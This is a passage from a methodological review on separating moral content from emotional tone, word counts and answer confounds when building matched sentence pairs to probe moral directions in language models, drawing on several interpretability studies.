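Several small differences can add up to a strong cue even if each looks harmless. The second step therefore gives all the measured properties to one classifier, which tries to tell moral halves from immoral ones. It should receive at least word counts, a sentiment score, length and perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

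perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token k, given the tokens before it))

where N is the number of tokens. Awkward text scores high, so perplexity can expose a set in which the immoral halves are stilted. As with lexical floors, both halves of a pair must go into the same data split.

Scoring one text at a time can hide a consistent difference within pairs. Suppose pleasantness ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on each side, the moral halves are 0.3 more pleasant on average, and the ratings of the two halves have a correlation of 0.9. A classifier that scores single texts by pleasantness alone will be right about 56% of the time, which is close to chance and makes the pairs look nearly matched. But the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.45, so choosing the more pleasant half of each pair will be right about 75% of the time. Researchers should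 report both the single-text and within-pair accuracy, because a direction computed by subtraction averages the differences within pairs.

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with such baselines. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), for example, a probe had to identify which of ten emotions a text described.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
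| Probe on the model's initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Word counts alone account for most of the 63.6% score, even though it is well above guessing. The shuffled-label result checks the procedure itself, since a score well above 10% would have meant that information about the test labels was leaking into training. The equivalent check for moral pairs is to swap the two labels at random within each pair.

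Word counts sometimes classify text better than activations do. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares word counts with an activation-based method, using the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), word counts reached 0.981, while the activation method reached 0.932 in one model and 0.669 in another. For sentiment, the activation method did better, with 0.966 and 0.972 against 0.834 for word counts. The comparison is a little unfair to the activation method, which is "zero-label", because the word-count classifier was trained on labelled text. Still, reporting only the 0.932 would hide the fact that word counts detect jailbreaks better.

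*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, argues that high scores are no evidence of sophisticated inference if a simple word-count model already does nearly perfectly. The audit uses linear classifiers partly because they assign one weight to each word. To find out which pairs need repair, a researcher can delete the words with the largest weights and retrain the classifier. If accuracy drops to about 50%, a few words were responsible, and rewriting the pairs that contain them should be enough. If accuracy barely changes, the cue is spread through the whole set.

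A baseline classifier that scores near 50% is evidence that the pairs are matched only on the properties it includes, and only if it had enough pairs to learn from. To check whether it had enough, one can plant a weak cue in a copy of the data, such as adding "today" to 60% of the moral halves and 40% of the immoral ones. If the classifier can't detect this cue, its failure to detect others is only weak evidence that the pairs are matched.

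### Letting software choose the pairs

If either check reveals a difference, a researcher with pairs to spare can keep a better-balanced subset. Choosing by hand is slow and makes it easy to favor pairs that suit one's hypothesis. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) reviews programs that psychologists have written for the same task. MATCH searches for pairs of items that are close on every control property. SOS starts from a random selection and repeatedly swaps items to improve the balance between whole sets. BALI uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate lists.

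Liben-Nowell and colleagues wrote their own version as an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem in which each item is either in or out. It adapts easily to moral pairs. Let x_i be 1 if pair i stays and 0 if it goes, and let Δ_ij be the difference between its halves on property j. To keep n pairs, the solver needs

Σ x_i = n and |Σ x_i·Δ_ij| ≤ n·δ_j for every property j

where δ_j is the largest average difference the researcher will accept. Giving the candidates random weights and asking for the lightest valid selection produces a different balanced set on each run.

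Those different sets can support different conclusions. Liben-Nowell and colleagues had data on how well people recognised 1,081 spoken words in a noisy recording. They tested three properties of words, including the clustering coefficient, which is high when the words that sound like a given word also sound like one another. Earlier studies with balanced word lists had found that high clustering makes a word harder to recognise.

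Liben-Nowell and colleagues could build balanced lists of 50 words in which any of the three properties seemed to help recognition, and others in which it seemed to hurt, by looking at the results while choosing. They then made 5,000 selections without looking at the results. Clustering had a significant effect in only 105 of them, 41 in one direction and 64 in the other, and it had no significant effect across all 1,081 words. Word frequency has a real effect, but it did not show up in 27% of the selections. They advise using more items and analysing them by regression instead of splitting them into balanced high and low groups. Moral pairs have two sides by design, so it is more practical to select the pairs before seeing any activations, repeat the selection several times and report how much the direction changes.

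Software can balance only properties that someone has measured, and measurement error can leave the true values unbalanced. Suppose the moral halves of the candidate pairs are 2 points more pleasant on average, and 30% of the variation in the measured differences is noise. If the program keeps pairs with a measured difference of zero, many of them will be pairs whose rating errors cancelled a real difference. If the true differences and the noise are normally distributed, the expected true difference among the kept pairs is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. New raters should therefore rate the kept pairs.

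A program cannot find good pairs in a pool that has none. If every wrong act in the pool is grimmer than the right act it is paired with, no selection will balance them. If there are only a few exceptions, the program will keep those, however odd they are. Politzer-Ahles and Chen describe a similar problem with word length. In a language where verbs tend to be shorter than nouns, lists of verbs and nouns with equal average lengths must contain unusually long verbs and unusually short nouns. Similarly, a tone-matched set will contain unusually grim right acts and unusually pleasant wrong acts.

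### Comparing the moral direction with a sentiment direction

The third step uses the model. The researcher needs a sentiment direction from texts in which nobody does anything right or wrong, such as those in Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*. One set contains "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected from", and a neutral version about receiving an email. Subtracting the average activation on the unpleasant texts from the average on the pleasant ones gives the sentiment direction d. Its cosine with the moral direction v is

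cos(v, d) = (v · d) / (|v| |d|)

A cosine near zero between the moral direction and a sentiment direction is not reliable evidence that the moral direction is free of tone. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen2.5 models. They subtracted the average of the four unpleasant ones from the average of the four pleasant ones and compared the result with sentiment directions from film reviews and tweets. These ought to be similar, since joy and praise are both pleasant, but the cosines were between 0.04 and 0.23.

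Khan and colleagues also measured coverage, which is the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies within the space spanned by all eight emotion directions:

coverage = |Q Qᵀ d|² / |d|²

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the space, so Q Qᵀ d is the part of d inside it. With one emotion direction, coverage would be the square of the cosine.

| Model and texts | Cosine | Cosine after clean-up | Coverage | Coverage by a random space |
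|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.04 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.23 | 0.55 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 | 59% | 1.1% |
| 3B, tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 | 57% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a cosine of 0.04 corresponds to less than 0.2% of the squared length, but the emotion space as a whole covers 50%. So some combination of the emotion directions has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.7, with sentiment, but it isn't the simple difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

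The clean-up helps to explain why. In both models, a single axis accounted for over 99% of the variation in activations on neutral text. When Khan and colleagues removed that axis from the emotion directions, the cosines rose to between 0.55 and 0.72. A large irrelevant component can hide a small relevant one. For example, the vectors (1, 10) and (1, 0) have a cosine of only 0.10, but removing the second coordinate makes them identical. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a similar clean-up that removes ten components from its direction for pleasantness. The clean-up can also remove something relevant, so it is best to report the figures with and without it.

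The researcher checks a moral direction by putting v in place of d and building Q from several tone directions, such as those for fear, disgust, joy and general sentiment. A random space of k dimensions covers k/D of a vector on average, where D is the number of dimensions in the activations. This baseline is too low, because directions derived from text overlap for many reasons. The non-moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson used for comparison hardly overlapped when each concept had its own matched neutral texts, but their average cosine was 0.53 when all six concepts shared the same 40 neutral statements. A moral direction and a sentiment direction should therefore not share neutral texts, and a fair baseline needs directions for unrelated concepts built the same way.

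Noise also lowers a cosine, so a small set of pairs can look free of tone only because its direction is imprecise. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction it would settle on given unlimited data, and their errors are unrelated, a true cosine of 0.5 will appear as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

Tone can still have a sizable effect on the scores when the cosine between the moral direction and a tone axis is low and accurately measured. Suppose the cosine is 0.2, and two texts differ by 2 units in morality and 10 in tone. The tone difference then adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 units to the difference in their scores, about as much as morality does. Scoring the PhD sentences along the moral direction would show this effect directly.

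The comparison should cover every layer, because a researcher who picks one in advance can't know whether tone is easy to read there. Venkatesh replaced activations one layer at a time in three small models and found that bad news had the most effect 14–27% of the way through the network, and good news 53–66% of the way through. The early peak for bad news may be partly an artifact. Venkatesh looked for the layer with the largest change in a score that bad news lowers. If the sign of the change counted, the search would have favored layers where bad news had the least effect.

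If the overlap is high, the problem may be in the pairs or in how the model represents morality. Testing transfer to pairs with a different tone can help distinguish the two.

### Testing transfer to different confounds

Testing on new pairs is essential because components look more specific on the pairs researchers used to find them, as Liga and colleagues report. But a confounded direction will still pass if the new pairs have the same confounds as the old ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examines a direction that passed its original test perfectly but hadn't captured what it was supposed to.

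Llama 3.2 1B had to decide whether the second sentence in a logic problem follows from the first (entailment) or contradicts it. It answered "entailment" almost every time. It was right about problems such as "Alice is a friend of Bob", therefore "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

To fix this, Yuan and Vlachos took 100 contradictions that the model had answered correctly with the help of worked examples and 100 that it had got wrong. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The problems were reasonably well matched, since both groups contained contradictions, but every correct answer was "contradiction" and every wrong one was "entailment". They call this a label-outcome confound. The subtraction could yield a direction for recognising contradictions or merely one for saying "contradiction".

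Adding the direction to the model's activations raised its accuracy on contradictions from zero to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then tested it on 500 problems that used rules the model already handled well. A real improvement in reasoning should not have changed performance on these, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the steered model labelled 298 valid inferences as contradictions.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" in the model's output gave the same accuracy as adding the direction on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding the direction only at the answer word produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning before the answer produced none.

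At least two models were good enough at the easy rules for the main test to apply, but Yuan and Vlachos report its result for only one of them. Their results for weaker steering also conflict. They write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but a table shows 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at three lower strengths. The collapse at the chosen strength is clear, but the direction may not be useless at every strength.

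The same confound can easily enter a study of moral pairs. If every prompt ends with "Is this wrong?" and the researcher records activations just before the answer, the immoral halves are also the ones to which the model is about to say "yes". Asking "Is this acceptable?" in a second set of prompts reverses the link. A direction from the first set should then face test pairs that change one confound at a time:

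| What the direction captured | New wording, same confounds | Tone reversed | Question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral valence | High accuracy | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Emotional tone | High accuracy | Below 50% | High accuracy |
| The coming answer | High accuracy | High accuracy | Below 50% |

A pair with reversed tone could contrast a painful duty with a charming swindle. In this test, unlike when measuring a lexical floor, the researcher must leave accuracies below 50% unadjusted, because they are the clearest sign of a confound.

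The scoring has to suit the new texts, because a change in wording can shift a probe's scores. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on short statements and tested them on longer moral dilemmas, each paired with a neutral text. With the original cut-off between moral and neutral, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. When the test was only whether the moral text scored higher than its partner, average accuracy was above 90%. The new register had shifted all the scores, so the old cut-off was in the wrong place, but the probes' directions still distinguished the moral text from the neutral one within pairs. Reporting only the accuracy at the old cut-off would have wrongly suggested that the directions were unusable.

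## What have controlled pairs shown about moral concepts inside models?

Four studies from 2026 use enough of these controls to provide some evidence about how models represent right and wrong, but none uses all of them. Their results fit two interpretations. The first is that a model has one general representation of good and bad, which it applies to thefts, rude remarks and flat tyres alike, and adds some information about whether the matter is moral. The second is that the model represents morality separately from other kinds of good and bad, but current pairs isolate that representation poorly.

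The readings predict different results when a researcher interferes with a model. If moral verdicts depend mostly on a general representation of good and bad, disabling it should damage moral and non-moral verdicts about equally, and deleting specifically moral information should have little effect. If a model has separate machinery for morality, disabling it should badly damage moral verdicts and leave the others mostly intact.

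### Attention heads that treat every standard alike

Liga and colleagues looked for components specific to morality in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They again used activation patching, copying one attention head's output at a time from the better half of a pair to the worse half. In each model, they picked the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality on their original pairs, then measured these heads' share of the total effect on the new, more closely matched pairs.

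The heads carried a similar share on moral pairs and on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, so they did not appear to specialise in morality. The ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall inside 0.8 to 1.25, the range that the researchers had decided, before running the models, to treat as no meaningful specialisation. In individual models the ratio ranged from 0.70 to 1.22, below the 1.5 that they would have called a strong moral preference.

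The ten heads do matter to the verdict. Even without "morally" in the prompt, they carried four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random. They just matter for every kind of verdict:

| Ratio of the ten heads' shares | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs to pairs about other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Other norms to good or bad luck | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Other norms to good or bad things | 1.19 | 1.21 |

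The luck pairs are ones like "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair".

To check whether the result depended on the choice of heads, Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads using a random half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favored moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, while heads chosen the same way on other norms favored other norms by 1.01. A moral advantage appeared only when the prompt omitted its two opening sentences about a sunny day and a flat tyre (1.18, against 0.93 for heads chosen on other norms). Without the word "morally", the advantage reversed.

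Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the model depends on that head. To test for dependence, the researchers replaced the ten heads' output with its average. When the prompt included "morally", this removed a median of 23% of the score gap between the halves of a moral pair, compared with 18% when the prompt left the word out. On pairs about other norms, it removed 28% and 21%.

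Liga and colleagues repeated the test on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. Removing the ten heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads, so the heads also matter for text that they did not write themselves. But these scenarios are not matched for tone. One acceptable scenario is "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people", and one unacceptable scenario is "I smothered the crying baby in my arms".

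The same problem affects the main result, because the pairs about conduct and those about luck also differ in tone. If a head responded only to pleasantness, every ratio in the table's first two rows would be near 1. Liga and colleagues call the ten heads part of an evaluation circuit, but their data would fit a circuit for emotional tone about as well.

The heads might also do something more superficial, such as helping the model choose between words like "good" and "bad". Liga and colleagues tested this by showing both halves of a pair as options A and B and measuring the model's choice of letter. Removing the ten heads still reduced the gap by a median of 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other norms. However, it reduced the gap more than removing any random set of heads did in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for other norms, and in two models the gap grew. So in about half of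 the models, the heads may affect how a verdict is worded more than they affect the judgment behind it.

### Moral information with a small effect on the verdict

The models can distinguish between the standards, even though the heads respond to all of them in the same way. When a prompt gave five example sentences and then ended in "is a matter of", the standard the models preferred matched the human raters' choice for 81% to 92% of the phrases, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

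Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to test whether verdicts depend on this information. The lens estimates, from the activations at one layer, which words the model is likely to produce. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, it supplied a direction for words such as "morality". Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, shrank the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Other verdicts weakened less or not at all. Because the direction came from the category words and not from the pairs, fitting it to the pairs could not have inflated the effect.

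This 2% to 11% is the clearest sign that the model uses specifically moral information, but it is small next to the 18% to 23% that ten heads account for, which favors the first reading. The 2% to 11% may be too low, though. A linear classifier could identify a phrase's standard from the ten heads' output with 83% accuracy, and it did equally well on the output of ten random heads. Information this widespread could easily survive the removal of one direction at one layer, so the 2% to 11% measures only that direction's contribution to the effect of the model's moral information.

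Most of the neurons that best distinguish moral pairs from other norms respond to the kind of situation, not to the moral standard. In four Llama models, disabling the top 25 of these neurons per layer cut the moral gap by 5% to 9% and barely changed the others, which seemed to be better evidence for the second reading. Liga and colleagues then wrote 23 "twins", which describe the same scenario but change who bears the consequence. In one twin, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral failing, while driving off without fastening your own is only imprudent. Disabling the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally.

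However, a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral member of a twin pair 90% of the time without retraining. The two members share a topic and nearly all their words, so the models' activations do seem to distinguish moral matters from prudential ones. The members may still differ in tone, because an unbelted child is more upsetting than an unbelted adult. Three language models checked the twins, but no people did.

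The wording of the prompt affects how distinct morality appears. When the prompt ended with "morally", 12 of the 14 sets of sparse-autoencoder features had more features that separated moral pairs from other norms than features that separated one kind of norm from another. Without the word, only 3 sets did. The word "socially" had a similar but weaker effect on manners, setting those pairs apart in 5 sets. A researcher who always asks what is "morally" right may therefore find a moral category that the wording of the question helped create.

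For anyone subtracting averages, the most important result is that the moral direction largely overlaps with a direction for other norms. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from moral pairs, such as comforting a crying child versus mocking one, and another from pairs about other norms, such as inspecting a tent versus forgetting it. In both cases, they subtracted the average of the worse halves from the average of the better ones. The two directions had cosines between 0.72 and 0.94, depending on the model, so between 52% and 88% of the moral direction's squared length lies along the other one. Adding the direction for other norms to the activations made all 14 models more favorable about moral conduct, as well as about strawberries and harvests.

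### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

If a model uses one sense of good and bad for everything, morality should influence its judgments of unrelated properties. Cho and colleagues tested this with sentences whose morality varies independently of their grammar, or of the price of an object in the background. Native English speakers, 41 per sentence, rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05.

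Many models did worse. People gave 8.2 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while Qwen2.5 7B gave it −3.8. A sentence about funding clean water with "my retirement saving" instead of "savings" got 5.0 from people and 9.3 from the model. The table shows how closely six models' ratings followed morality and the property they were supposed to rate. (For price, "morality" means the model's own morality ratings, and the comparison uses the logarithm of the retail price.)

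| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and people's | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

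Gemma 3 4B rates a watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation as worth more than a clock in a shop selling fake medicine, almost regardless of what either costs. Morality hardly affects the price ratings of the larger closed models. Part of this difference is arithmetic. Morality and price are nearly uncorrelated in these sentences, so the squares of a model's correlations with each can't add up to much more than 1. If a model's price ratings correlate at 0.95 with real prices, they can correlate at only about 0.31 with morality. But morality doesn't always influence the ratings of models that judge prices poorly. GPT-4o mini's price ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with real prices and 0.00 with morality.

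The influence ran in only one direction, since grammar and price hardly affected the models' morality ratings, which had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with people's. This counts against the simplest version of the first reading. If every rating came from one scale of good and bad, bad grammar should have made models rate a kidney donation as less virtuous. One explanation is that models have a separate representation of morality. Another is that the moral differences in these sentences, which range from saving a life to mass murder, are so much larger than the differences in grammar that they outweigh them on any shared scale.

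Cho and colleagues then changed the activations while three of the models gave their ratings:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here v is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along v. Setting α = 2 reflects the activation, so text that lay far towards "good" now lies equally far towards "bad". Only reflection gave reliable results. In Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer, and brought grammar ratings closer to people's. Control ratings, such as the size of animals and the temperature of US states, did not change.

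So something along v does interfere with the other ratings. But the improvement is not what one would expect if all of the moral influence passed through v. Suppose that a price rating is

a·p + c·m

where p is the real price and m is morality, and the two are uncorrelated. Reflecting all of the moral part gives a·p − c·m, which has exactly the same correlation with p as before. The correlation improves if only part of the influence passes through v at that layer. If half of it does, the reversed half cancels the other half and leaves a·p.

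The morality ratings also show that moral information evidently reaches the answer by routes other than v. If v carried all the moral information, reflection should have turned the correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to about −0.92, but in the middle layers it fell only to 0.68. This is another reason not to take a small effect from removing one direction as proof that the model contains little moral information.

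The direction is poorly controlled because it comes from unpaired sentences about heroic and monstrous acts. These sentences differ in emotional tone at least as much as in morality, so reflecting the direction reverses the tone too. Cho and colleagues used the balanced sentences described earlier to address tone in the ratings, but they did not build a direction from them. Their study supports a shared sense of good and bad in some models, mostly open ones, but does not show how much of that sense is moral.

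### What six moral directions share

Reblitz-Richardson compared moral concepts with one another. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each on OLMo-2 1B, using 32 pairs of morally loaded and neutral text, and took each probe's weights as a direction. The average cosine between these directions was 0.26, against 0.013 for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), each with pairs of the same design.

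A simple model helps to interpret the 0.26. Write the direction for concern i as

d_i = √c · u + √(1 − c) · s_i

where u is a direction common to all six, the s_i are specific to each concern, and all of these are perpendicular and have length 1. Any two of the d_i then have a cosine of c. With c = 0.26, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared and three quarters is specific. OLMo-2 1B therefore has neither a single detector of moral content nor six unrelated ones. The exact proportion depends on the method. At the first layer, subtracting averages gave a mean cosine of 0.41, and probe weights gave 0.22.

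The six moral directions have a mean cosine near 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the six non-moral ones, but what they share may not be moral. The non-moral concepts, such as past tense and formality, have no reason to resemble one another, whereas betrayal, cruelty and cheating are all upsetting as well as morally loaded. The control that Reblitz-Richardson describes as missing could use six kinds of upsetting text without any wrongdoing, such as illness, bad weather and lost luggage, each with its own neutral partner. If their directions also had a mean cosine near 0.26, the part shared by the moral directions would probably be emotional. A simple first step would be to compare the six moral directions with the study's existing sentiment direction.

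The parts specific to each concern are uncertain too. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set of directions in OLMo-2 7B from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote and tested. The cosines between the two datasets' directions for the same concern were positive but only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the first dataset, the directions for different concerns had a mean cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. On average, the direction for a concern such as care was therefore more similar to the directions for other concerns in that dataset, such as fairness, than to the direction for the same concern in the vignettes.

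Noise explains some of this, because the second set of directions was computed from only five vignettes per concern. The rest presumably reflects differences in the texts, since the vignettes are longer and have no matched neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not a single dataset. The cosines do show some overlap, but they are small, which better supports the second reading's criticism of current pairs, that most of what such a direction captures may be specific to the texts that produced it.

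The study also tested what happens when two concerns conflict, such as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of pain. The direction for a conflict between care and authority should overlap with the directions for care and for authority. On average, 11.8% of a conflict direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns, compared with 4.4% for pairs of unrelated concerns. A general sense of good and bad would contribute equally to every concern, so it could not produce this difference. The difference might still come from shared vocabulary, because texts about nurses and patients use similar words whether or not they involve a dilemma.

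### Moral wrongs and breaches of convention

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares moral wrongs with breaches of social convention, a more demanding contrast than a comparison with neutral text. The researchers expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 220 scenarios for each of five concerns (all of the above except liberty), plus 216 about conventions. In each of 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation on the convention scenarios from the average on each concern. Both sets of scenarios describe bad behavior, so the subtraction should remove much of the general difference between good and bad.

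They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models without instruction tuning, posts about a concern scored higher than comparison posts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The effect is modest even in Qwen2.5 7B, the best of these models, where a random post about a concern outscored a random comparison post 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

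These figures are somewhat too high because they come from the layer with the largest separation, chosen on the same posts. At some other layers, posts about a concern scored lower along the direction than comparison posts. In Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, this happened at a third of the layers, on average across the five concerns. Instruction tuning reduced the share to 4%.

The paper is also not quite clear about the comparison posts in the Reddit test, calling them "social norm" posts in some places and non-moral posts in others. If they just lack moral content, the test shows that the directions detect moral language, but not that they distinguish moral wrongs from bad manners.

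The researchers checked the scenarios for length and tone, and report similar lengths and no general shift towards negative sentiment. Their averages are less reassuring for some of the concerns:

| Scenarios | Average number of words | Average sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 14.1 | −0.07 |
| Fairness | 12.9 | +0.04 |
| Loyalty | 14.7 | +0.21 |
| Authority | 13.0 | −0.19 |
| Sanctity | 12.6 | −0.03 |
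| Social norms | 11.9 | +0.01 |

The 2.8-word difference in length between loyalty and social norms scenarios amounts to 1.7 standard deviations because lengths vary so little within each group. A classifier using only word count could label about 80% of the scenarios in these two groups correctly. For authority, the difference in sentiment is about one standard deviation. The sentiment scores come from a program that relies largely on a list of rated words. It gives loyalty scenarios the most positive average score even though they describe disloyal acts, so it is a poor measure of how unpleasant the conduct is. Human ratings would show whether moral wrongs are more upsetting to read about than breaches of convention, as one would expect.

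Steering gave stronger results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the concern's direction to the activations shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire towards that concern, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This shows that the models use these directions, but the questionnaire measures what a model cares about, not whether it can tell right from wrong.

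Liga and colleagues tried a similar direction, the average over moral phrases minus the average over phrases about other norms. It made all 14 of their models more likely to call a matter moral when asked. But when the prompt didn't ask for a category, it lowered every kind of evaluation, moral or not. So a direction can really represent "this is a moral matter" and still contribute little to the model's verdict on that matter.

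The two studies of moral concerns also found different relationships among the concerns. In OLMo-2 1B, care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, sanctity was distinct from the other concerns, including care, in 12 of 14 models, while loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14. The studies used different models, texts and measures, any of which could explain the discrepancy, so it is too early to conclude from either one how language models organise morality.

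### Weighing the two readings

The evidence favors the first reading for the step that produces the verdict. Moral and other verdicts depend on the same attention heads, and nearly the same direction moves both. In some models, the moral content of a sentence even affects ratings of its grammar. The second reading better fits the information that precedes the verdict, since models can distinguish moral wrongs from imprudence when the topic is held fixed. The two readings are compatible if a model first identifies the kind of matter and then uses shared machinery to evaluate it as good or bad.

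The way researchers measure verdicts may exaggerate how much moral judgments share with other judgments inside a model. Liga and colleagues scored every kind of pair with the same answer words, and Cho and colleagues used the same numerical scale for every rating. Even a model that represented morality entirely separately would have to convert that representation into "good", "bad" or a number to answer, and the parts that do this would seem to handle judgments in general.

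None of the four studies tested components or directions on pairs in which the moral half is the less pleasant one. Liga and colleagues came closest, with 73 pairs whose halves differ only in a neutral word, such as "with" or "without". On these pairs, the effect of the moral neurons survived in two of the four Llama models. In those two, it was therefore not just a response to unpleasant words, though it could still be a response to the unpleasantness of the whole phrase.

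Patching the ten heads on pairs with reversed tone would be more informative. In the earlier pair, a man smashes a car window to reach either a choking baby or a birthday cake. A researcher could copy a head's output from the baby version into the cake version. The model's answer should then move towards "right" if the head carries the moral verdict, or towards "wrong" if it carries the unpleasantness of an emergency. The test works only if people rate the rescue as less pleasant than the cake version, and they may well not.

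## How far can matching go before the pairs become unnatural?

The choking-baby test may fail because it is hard to write a rescue that people find less pleasant to read about than fetching a birthday cake. Authors run into this kind of problem more often as they tighten the matching, because they have fewer sentences to choose from, and the ones they find look less like ordinary right and wrong. A more fundamental concern is that if feelings are part of moral judgment, matching them exactly removes part of what the researcher wanted to study.

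### Each rule leaves fewer sentences

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, ran into the practical problem decades ago. They kept discovering properties of words and sentences that affect processing, and each was one more thing to hold constant in later experiments. In the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) asked whether anyone would still be able to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990. Psycholinguists still run experiments, but Sassenhagen and Alday accept that even strict matching can't control every characteristic.

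Adding rules can eliminate most drafts even when the rules don't conflict. If 70% of an author's drafts pass each of seven independent rules, only 8% pass all seven, so the author has to write about 2,400 drafts to get 200 pairs.

Rules that conflict are worse. Reblitz-Richardson needed about five passes of rewriting to finish the 200 compositional pairs, because two of the requirements were in "genuine tension". A verdict that depends on how several words combine is easiest to reverse by changing several words, but the halves also had to share at least 60% of their content words. If each half has n content words and the author swaps k of them, the rule is

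(n − k)/n ≥ 0.6, or n ≥ 2.5k

Swapping two words requires a sentence with at least five content words, and swapping four requires at least ten. So the author must either write longer sentences or settle for a smaller contrast. Two of the eight sample pairs end in "today", which adds nothing to the story but counts as shared content, so it may be padding. One of them describes a man who keeps a secret "to keep his sister hurt today", a phrase few people would write.

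Matching for pleasantness conflicts with moral contrast even more directly. Suppose a researcher draws random pairs of texts from a large collection and keeps only those whose halves are equally pleasant. If morality and pleasantness follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of r, the moral difference within the remaining pairs has a standard deviation of

√(2(1 − r²))

measured in standard deviations of morality. The table shows how many of these pairs would still have a clear moral difference at the correlations that psychologists found.

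| Collection | Correlation | Differ by at least 1 standard deviation | Differ by at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality and pleasantness unrelated | 0 | 48% | 16% |
| Photographs | 0.87 | 15% | 0.4% |
| Written episodes | 0.96 | 1.2% | Fewer than one in a million |

Writing pairs to order works much better than drawing texts at random. But the texts needed are still rare in ordinary material, and this affects the finished pairs.

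### Matching one property can unmatch another

The pairs that remain after matching tend to have a milder moral contrast. By the same formula, exact matching on pleasantness cuts the typical moral difference to about half its usual size in the photographs and to about a quarter in the written episodes. If the moral difference is halved, a researcher needs four times as many pairs to measure it with the same relative precision, unless the matching also reduces the random variation between pairs.

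The pairs that survive matching can also differ in new ways. In *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1970) argued that matching two groups of people on one variable can systematically unmatch them on others. Schizophrenia, for example, often interrupts people's education. If researchers match patients and healthy people on years of schooling, they will tend to pick patients who stayed in school despite the illness. Those patients may have milder symptoms or more support from their families, so the groups now differ in ways they didn't before.

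*Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design* (Breaugh and Arnold, 2007) uses simulations to show that this "systematic unmatching" and results that don't generalise are major limitations of matching. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* describes a related problem, the "matching fallacy", in which matching on intelligence produces unrepresentative groups and can dilute real differences between them.

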